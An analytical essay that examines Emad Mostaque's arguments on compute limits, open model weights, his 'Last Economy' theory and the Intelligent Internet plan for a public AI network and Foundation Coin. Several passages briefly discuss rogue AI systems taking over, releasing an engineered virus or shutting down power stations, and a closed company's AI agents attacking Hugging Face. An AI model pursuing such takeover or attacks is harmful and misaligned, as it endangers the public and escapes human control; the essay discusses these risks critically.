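Many proposals for slowing AI down depend on computing power. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for the model's power. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued that training was by far the most promising choke point because it is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment and expertise. He saw relatively little hope of controlling what people build on a model once it has been trained, and almost none if its weights are already public.

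Mostaque thinks this choke point is disappearing. He told Shapira that the world already has enough computing power to build superintelligence. He thinks genius means finding the shortest path to an answer, so it looks more like one person asking the right question than "a million Einsteins in a data center". Shapira agreed and pointed out that Einstein's brain ran on about 20 watts.

If they are right, a developer could build a dangerous system with a training run too small to break the limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, until it covered many ordinary companies and universities. Mostaque said in the summer debate that the leading models were already below 10^27 operations, a level people had discussed years earlier as the threshold for a pause.

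The human brain shows that very efficient intelligence is possible, but not that anybody is close to building it. The speed at which small open models catch up is better evidence for Mostaque. In the spring he said that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters matched the best models of the previous summer, a lag of roughly nine months. By summer he said that a new Qwen had reached the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been among the leading models when he spoke to Shapira. These are his own comparisons, but they roughly fit the wider picture. At the end of 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by some months.

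A lag that short is evidence that a limit on computing would not hold for decades, but it doesn't show that computing has stopped mattering. Companies with enormous numbers of chips still tend to reach each new level of capability first. Others follow partly by training on the output of those companies' models, since copying a capability is usually cheaper than discovering it.

Mostaque partly accepts this. In the summer debate he said that a model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on a million chips, would be a real danger, and that governments could potentially regulate training on that scale. This is compatible with believing that superintelligence needs no more computing power than exists now, if giant training runs are only one of several routes to it. Limits on computing would then close one dangerous route and gain some time, but they would not be enough by themselves.

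### Why give everyone the weights?

Yampolskiy put the obvious objection to Mostaque in Into the Impossible. He said it makes very little sense to believe there is a 50% chance of killing eight billion people and then to give "every psychopath access to the cutting-edge intelligence weapon". Openness improves a printer driver because many people can look for faults and fix them. But extra copies of an agent that nobody understands or controls don't make it any easier to control, and they put it in the hands of more people who might misuse it.

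The objection gets stronger as the stakes grow. If eight billion lives are at risk, each extra percentage point of risk means 80 million expected deaths, so even a small increase in risk from open release would need a very large benefit to justify it. The release also could not be undone, as Stable Diffusion showed.

Mostaque replied, "I would agree with that, actually", then added that "it's coming anyway". He had told Shapira that a model is just a file, which people can copy, and that security at the AI labs is so bad that we should assume North Korea, China and Russia already have the best weights. He offered no evidence of these thefts. Even if they have happened, three governments having a model is different from everyone having it on their laptops.

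The strength of the argument from inevitability depends on who is releasing the model. If a comparable model is already available, another adds little danger. This is true of most of what Intelligent Internet has published, including the medical model it built on Qwen3. The argument is much weaker for a company at the frontier, whose release would give everyone new abilities months sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare.

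He also argues that defenders need open models. He says Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, to defend itself in July because the leading closed models' cybersecurity abilities were restricted. METR's investigation supports the account of the attack, but the account of the defence comes from Mostaque. If he is right, a company attacked by a closed company's agents had to use an open model to defend itself, which supports his argument. But developers could also give vetted security teams unrestricted closed models without giving attackers the same access.

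Mostaque's last answer was that he isn't building the dangerous kind of AI. Yampolskiy asked whether Intelligent Internet's products were general superintelligences or narrow tools, and Mostaque said they were narrow tools: competent civil servants, doctors and lawyers. Yampolskiy replied, "God bless you", and the disagreement mostly ended there.

Yampolskiy was lenient with Mostaque. Yampolskiy's own example of a narrow system is one trained only on protein data, which can fold proteins but can't play chess or discuss philosophy. Mostaque had told Shapira that his company was building "a general purpose agent", and its medical model started out as a general language model. Mostaque intends these tools for narrow uses, but that is a weaker safeguard than their being unable to do anything else. They are also far from superintelligent, which is probably the better defence.

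#### The two buttons

Keating asked both guests to imagine two buttons. One would permanently pause all frontier training worldwide, and the other would instantly release the weights of every frontier model. Mostaque said he would "definitely pause all Frontier training forever". He added that open models would then catch up with the frontier anyway.

That answer is the most coherent version of his position. If training at the frontier stopped, everyone would eventually have AI about as capable as today's best models, and nobody would have anything much stronger. Someone who thinks most of the danger lies in future models could want both the pause and the sharing.

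But Mostaque doesn't expect the pause. He told Shapira that a treaty to let countries halt AI development together would be valuable, but that it was probably too late. Without a pause, nothing limits how capable models become, and his reasons for sharing this year's models will apply just as well to next year's. His own estimate of the risk implies that those reasons must stop applying at some point, but he hasn't said where that point is.

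Yampolskiy thinks a halt is possible because it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people getting rich from AI, who would die with the rest. He thinks narrow systems could provide at least 90% of the benefits. Mostaque also has some hope for a halt. He reminded Keating that the world has agreements on biological and nuclear weapons, and suggested trying to persuade large investors such as SoftBank to stop funding the biggest models.

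### Could a public network lower the risk?

Mostaque expects no pause, so he wants to build a "countervailing force", a network of public AI that would give every person an agent and every government an open adviser. Shapira asked what his p(doom) would be if everybody supported the plan. Mostaque said it would be lower, but he found it "tough to see it go below thirty, forty percent".

Some of the benefits he expects from the network are fairly ordinary. Politicians would understand the technology better, and personal agents could protect people from manipulation by other AIs. Public bodies would also become some of the biggest customers of OpenAI and Anthropic and could press them to behave better, though he said of this only "Maybe they will, maybe they won't".

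He makes a bolder claim by analogy with Bitcoin. Thousands of computers hold copies of Bitcoin's record of payments, and some of them compete to add to it by doing large amounts of computation. The network accepts the version with the most computation behind it, so an attacker would have to outcompute all the honest participants combined to rewrite the record. Mostaque hopes that a rogue AI would likewise have to overcome the computing power of the whole public network before it could do "real lasting damage".

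Shapira asked why a hostile AI would need to beat the network when it could take over the world instead. Bitcoin's defence works because an attacker who wants to change the record has to go through the network, but it protects only the record. An AI that released an engineered virus or shut down the power stations would not need to outcompute the network.

Mostaque replied that the question was whether a large network of people and AIs working together would be more robust than a single AI that copies itself. The network might be more robust if it detected an attack early and helped people respond. But he had already agreed with Shapira that AIs will eventually beat any group of humans every time, and "to a vast degree", so the network would have to depend on its own AIs. He accepts that these could go rogue too, though he thinks transparency makes this less likely.

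The analogy also conflicts with his belief that superintelligence needs very little computing and that the right question is worth more than a data centre. If that is true, having more chips than the attacker is a poor defence. The network also wouldn't have more chips for a long time, since he estimates that the public sector has less than 1% of the world's AI computing. There is no calculation behind the original 50%, and he gives none for the fall to 30 or 40%, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether the network had worked.

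## The Last Economy and the plan for publicly owned AI

Mostaque would want a public AI network even if no AI ever turned on its makers, because he expects most people to lose their economic value. He makes this case in *The Last Economy*, a book his company, Intelligent Internet, released in August 2025. In an accompanying post of the same title, he presents the book as the first part of "a unified theory of economics".

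### From land to intelligence

The first chapter, Intelligent Internet's *The Intelligence Inversion*, is a short history of what has made people rich. For ten thousand years it was land. Factories then made labour more valuable than land, and in the 20th century machines and software made capital more valuable than labour. Around 2000 capital became less physical. Instagram, for example, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Mostaque dates the latest change, which he calls the *Intelligence Inversion*, to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He argues that intelligence, once a scarce kind of labour inside people's heads, is becoming a kind of capital that its owners can copy.

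His main evidence is that in early 2023 a typical American writer earned about $35 an hour, while GPT-4 could produce a 750-word draft for about six cents. People need food, homes and sleep, while software needs only electricity. Mostaque calls this difference the "Metabolic Rift", and it is why he thinks this inversion is the last. When machines took over manual work, people could move to work that used their minds, but he sees no other kind of work for them to move to next.

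If he is right, wages will no longer distribute most income. *Moonshots EP 184* (2025), a set of notes on a podcast interview he gave that July, explains why he thinks central banks couldn't fix this. When a central bank cuts interest rates, companies usually borrow, expand and hire. If they can expand by buying AI agents instead of hiring people, rate cuts no longer create jobs.

He also thinks governments will misread what is happening, because GDP adds up what people pay for. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid course, GDP falls even though the student learns just as much. Mostaque calls this the "abundance trap". In Intelligent Internet's *The MIND of a Civilization*, he describes a replacement for GDP that multiplies material, intelligence, network (mostly trust) and diversity capital, so a country with none of one kind scores zero.

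The complaint about GDP is sound, and economists have made it for decades. The replacement is weaker, though some of its ingredients are reasonable, such as the variety of a country's exports and the freedom of its press, which Intelligent Internet's *The MIND Dashboard* lists under diversity. But the formula multiplies diversity by material wealth, so halving either one lowers the result by the same amount, and Mostaque gives no evidence that the two losses are equally harmful.

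Some of his history is also questionable. He writes that the 94,000 workers who disappeared from Ford's River Rouge plant between 1930 and 1990 "found no jobs". American employment more than doubled in those 60 years, so most of the people who might have worked there must have worked somewhere else.

### The thousand days and the three futures

Mostaque says societies have roughly a thousand days to choose what comes next before the change becomes irreversible. In Intelligent Internet's *The Thousand-Day Window*, the book's introduction, he says it could be 800 or 1,200, which puts the end between autumn 2027 and late 2028. He bases the estimate on his own reading of how fast AI is improving, getting cheaper and spreading. He doesn't say what measurement could show, after the window closes, whether he was right.

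In Intelligent Internet's *The Three Futures*, Mostaque describes the three outcomes he thinks are possible. In Digital Feudalism, the default, a few companies own the AI and everyone else is a customer living on a basic income. He divides this world among five "digital duchies", though he names only Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In the Great Fragmentation, frightened countries build their own AI, stop sharing research and split the internet into separate networks by 2028. In Human Symbiosis, everyone has their own AI agent and intelligence is a shared resource. He thinks this future is unlikely, but hopes that a few cities, companies or online communities will try it and do so well that others copy them.

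Mostaque says that no other outcome is stable, and compares societies to a liquid that can freeze into only certain crystals. But physicists can work out which crystals are possible from the forces between the molecules, and he has no equivalent method for societies. Pesce, in *Notes on Digital Feudalism*, objects that even after a sudden change there would be a mixture of futures. That seems more likely, because a government can restrict foreign AI while a few companies dominate at home and some of its cities run public systems.

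### Why he rejects a tax-funded basic income

Mostaque thinks AI companies would be too powerful for the government to tax them and send everyone a cheque, as many people who expect mass unemployment want. In a passage quoted by *Universal Basic Income is an opportunity for the end of Oligarchic Inequity* (2025), he predicts a "subsistence level pacification tool". People would get enough to live on, but they would own nothing, and threatening to strike would give them no leverage because nobody would need their work.

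The economist Jesse Rothstein of the University of California, Berkeley, agrees about where the money would have to come from, saying in Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* that the only way to pay for it is to "massively tax" the people who own the machines. Experiments so far can't show whether that would work. Fortune (2026) counts 163 basic income pilots in the United States, 41 of them active, but none had to be funded by an economy in which most people had stopped earning.

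Epoch AI, a research group, has published the best reply to Mostaque. The group argues that rich people already pay taxes partly because other rich people's taxes fund the courts that punish evasion, and that this arrangement could continue indefinitely even if most people receiving the tax money produced nothing. It concedes that people might want a stronger guarantee. Mostaque is right to worry but wrong to treat failure as almost inevitable. His own plan has the same weakness, because AI companies strong enough to block a tax could probably also block a public competitor that needs chips, electricity and friendly laws.

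### What the 2026 papers change

In *The Last Economy*, Mostaque wrote that economics based on scarcity was about to lose its meaning. He now argues, in *Intelligent Economics*, dated May 2026, that when machines can make nearly everything, the last scarce factor is "doxa", the shared expectations that hold a community together. This account is based on a summary on *Common Wealth*, a website that presents four of his papers from 2026.

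He models each choice as a compromise between what is valuable and what is customary, with a "temperature" setting the balance. This description fits a formula that economists already use for people who can't study every option. In that formula, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to μ × e^(v/τ), where μ is how customary the option is, v is its value and τ is how hard it is to get information. Suppose 90% of people would follow custom and 10% would try something new that is worth one unit more. When τ is 1, about 23% choose the new option. When τ falls to 0.25, about 86% do. AI advice that makes information easier to get could therefore make customs collapse quickly. This idea is interesting and more careful than most of the book, but the formula doesn't predict how many people will have jobs.

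In the book, as Intelligent Internet reproduces it, Mostaque left the question of rights for conscious AI to the next generation. In the June paper on personhood, he answers it by saying that persons are "begotten, not made". In his view, a newborn baby is a person because of its origin, and no machine can become one, whatever it can do or feel. His choice of origin as the test protects people from losing their standing when machines outperform them, which his argument in the book required. It also means that an AI that really suffered would have no claim as a person.

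### Objections from economics

The standard argument against predictions of permanent mass unemployment is *comparative advantage*, which the economist Noah Smith applied to AI in 2024. Suppose an hour of computing can write 100 reports or handle 10 client visits, while an hour of a person's time produces one report or one visit. The AI is better at both, but each visit it handles takes time in which it could write 10 reports, while a person could write only one report in the time a visit takes. As long as computing is limited, it makes sense to leave the visits to people.

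Computing is limited because every copy of an AI needs chips and electricity, and both are scarce. Mostaque could answer that it won't stay limited, since he writes in *The Intelligence Inversion* that intelligence can now be "copied infinitely". If so, a visit wouldn't mean fewer reports. But that claim is too strong, and he partly accepts the limit by proposing a separate currency for physical goods.

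A better reply for him would be that comparative advantage guarantees people useful work but not enough pay to live on. In the example, nobody would pay a person more for a visit than the price of six minutes of computing, which is ten cents if computing costs a dollar an hour. The economist Pascual Restrepo similarly concludes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that once AI can do all the essential work, the cost of the computing that could replace a worker limits that worker's wage. Scarce energy would keep this limit higher for longer, though it could also make people's electricity more expensive.

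Slow adoption is a more immediate problem for the thousand-day window. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. When Nathan Labenz raised this forecast with Mostaque in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, Mostaque answered that people are slow to change their minds and most had only used older models. He said 95% of corporate AI projects had failed, according to an MIT study, because they used "the last generation" of models, which was six months old. He added that AI can spread faster than robots because people already have computers on their desks.

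That's a fair point about hardware. But a manager whose last project failed because the model was six months out of date has good reason to wait for the next one. Hospitals, courts and banks also have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and better models don't settle that.

Labenz also questioned the physics of Mostaque's "intelligence theory", which starts from the idea that the systems that last are those that model the world most accurately for the least effort. Labenz pointed out that a rock lasts longer than a person and predicts nothing. Mostaque replied that the theory covers only complex systems that adapt. That excludes rocks but not a brutal government that understands its enemies very well and lasts for centuries. A theory about what survives can't establish what is good for people, and the book moves from one to the other without much argument.

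### Three forecasts

Mostaque's forecasts are easier to test than his theory. In spring 2026, when US unemployment was 4.4%, he predicted that it would reach at least 6.4% by April 2028 and that young graduates would do worse. A two-point rise would put about 3.4 million more Americans out of work. The forecast is good in that it gives a number and a date, but a recession could make it come true even if AI had no effect on jobs. Unemployment also rose by two points between early 2001 and mid-2003.

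The evidence of job losses from AI is mixed so far. Fortune reports that Morgan Stanley found 8% net job losses from AI in Britain over a year. That figure can hardly describe the whole British economy, where a fall of that size would have been a national emergency. Amazon cut 30,000 corporate jobs in a few months, but had said earlier that the cuts were not about AI. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a real but slow decline in one of the most exposed jobs. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If companies were already replacing workers with AI on a large scale, output per worker should be rising quickly.

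He also said that automating keyboard work would soon cost about $10 a month, or roughly six cents for each hour of a full-time job. The *Remote Labor Index* tests something close to this by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This increase is strong evidence for Mostaque's view of how fast AI is progressing. But the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, so somebody has to check all of them, and that person costs far more than $10 a month.

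His third forecast was that existing data centre plans would provide enough computing. Chip buyers don't seem to agree. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in November 2026, according to Xinhua, and about 93% came from data centres. This doesn't refute him, since companies may be buying chips to train better models or to keep up with each other. A better test would be whether the price of running a given model keeps falling while demand grows.

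Two forecasts Mostaque made in 2023 are also still open. He said there would be no programmers in five years, which can be checked in 2028. He also said AI would be the biggest bubble of all time, which only a crash would confirm.

### How the public network would work

In 2024, after leaving Stability, Mostaque announced a decentralized AI project called Schelling AI. By July 2025 the idea had become a detailed plan for Intelligent Internet. *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* combines free AI agents with a digital currency that is supposed to pay for them.

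The agents are his *universal basic AI*, and every person would get one that works for them. You would create an account with a key stored on your own device, and your agent would split large tasks among temporary helpers. You would be entitled to a minimum amount of computing each day, though he doesn't say how much. You could get more by proving you are a unique human, lending your computer to the network or connecting a paid AI service. People with good computers and subscriptions would therefore still have better AI than people without them.

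*State champions*, which he then called National Champions, would supply the computing. There would be twelve at first, all organisations with large computer clusters, and eventually at least one per country. Mostaque now describes them as companies owned by the citizens of a state or country. The whitepaper calls them "validator franchises" and sets conditions for their hardware and deposits, but none for their shareholders.

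Champions would earn *Foundation Coin* through a system called Proof-of-Benefit. They would do useful work, such as answering people's questions or cleaning a public dataset, whereas Bitcoin pays computers for solving puzzles that have no other use. For each task, a champion would produce a receipt with a quality score. Champions would take turns proposing a block, the next page of the shared ledger, containing exactly one receipt. If champions holding two-thirds of the deposited coins approved, the network would accept the block and create new coins.

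Mostaque says this makes every coin "collateralized" by useful work, but collateral is something a lender can sell if the borrower stops paying, and nobody can sell an answer that a champion gave last year. The coin is worth something only if people want to buy it. His plan creates some demand by requiring coins for fees and making each country's local digital currency hold a reserve of them, but this works only if countries join.

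#### Who would get the coins

Foundation Coins would have the same 21 million limit as Bitcoin. The network would create 50 coins per block at first and then halve that reward at regular intervals. Mostaque wants a halving every two years, instead of every four as with Bitcoin. At each halving, the share of the 21 million coins already created is 1 − 2^(−t/h), where t is the number of years since launch and h is the number of years between halvings.

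| Years since launch | Foundation Coin, halving every two years | Bitcoin, halving every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | 75% |
| 12 | 98% | 88% |

His numbers aren't quite consistent. He promises slightly more than 99% after twelve years, but halving every two years gives 98.4%. He also sets the halving at every 210,000 blocks, the same interval as Bitcoin's, but gives no block time. Halvings would come every two years only if the network made blocks twice as fast as Bitcoin does.

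Mostaque says the fast schedule lets "broad ownership" form before better hardware makes inequality worse. That would be true if ownership were broad at the start. But if the twelve founding champions shared the new coins equally and the treasury took nothing, each would get 875,000 coins in the first two years. If 193 champions, one for each UN member, then shared everything created after year eight, each would get about 6,800.

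Early champions would also have more power, because votes depend on deposited coins. A country that joined later would probably have to buy the coins for its deposit from the early members. The founders would need very fast private connections to each other, so they would most likely come from rich countries or be large companies. If citizens really owned the champions, the coins would be spread more widely within each country, but the gap between early and late countries would remain. A slower schedule, or a reserve of coins for countries that join later, would do more for broad ownership.

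#### Who decides what counts as a benefit

At launch, the only benefits that earn coins are forms of computing: training models, running them, preparing data and coordinating agents. Teaching a child or curing a patient earns nothing unless AI computing is involved. Each block also creates the same number of coins whether the work barely qualified or helped a million people.

A champion could cheat by faking demand. Basic accounts need no identity check, so it could open thousands of them and earn coins by answering its own questions. Mostaque would cap each account's use and have monitoring agents rerun suspicious work. Rerunning the work would show that the computing happened, but not that anybody needed it. In *Master Plan*, Mostaque anticipates the complaint that people will game the agents, and replies that critics also doubted private rockets and electric cars.

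The founders would choose the first benefits and the pass marks. A fifteen-seat Oracle Council would later take over, and any change would need ten votes. An AI agent in each seat would analyse the proposal and vote, and human overseers would sign the result. The whitepaper doesn't explain who picks the overseers or how the seats are filled.

This is hard to reconcile with what Mostaque wrote a year later. In *The Last Republic*, one of the June 2026 papers on *Common Wealth*, he warns that a community can lose its freedom by letting a capable AI system write its rules, even if the system rules well. In his companion paper on law, he asks whether a change spreads power among independent parties or concentrates it. A council of AI agents that decides what the world's public money rewards, with people signing at the end, doesn't do well on that test.

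### What exists

Intelligent Internet has released useful things: an open-source agent called II-Agent, its medical models, and the datasets and data tools II-Thought and II-Commons. People outside the company can use and check them, which is more than most plans to remake the economy offer. However, they are ordinary AI products that work without a coin, a council or a state champion.

The currency was still a design when Mostaque published the whitepaper. He had not set the size of a champion's deposit, the penalty for cheating, the reserve behind local currencies or how the treasury would divide its funds between grants and destroying coins, and he gave no launch date. The notes in *Moonshots EP 184* record a promise that all proceeds from coin sales would pay for computing on problems such as cancer and autism. Launching a ledger that the public can inspect would let people check that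 promise.

Mostaque also promised a policy system for governments by September 2026 and has plans for India. Governments would also have to use the system, which would be harder to achieve than publishing the software. Neither the master plan nor the whitepaper names a country that has agreed to host a champion.

The largest gap in the plan is the ownership and control of the company. Mostaque signs the master plan as founder and chief executive, and in the whitepaper he explains how control of the network would pass to others over five phases. He doesn't say who owns Intelligent Internet's shares, who could remove him or whether the public would ever have a vote in the company. At Stability he came to think that his majority of the votes gave him too much power. He could publish his new company's owners and voting rules with almost no effort and no new technology.
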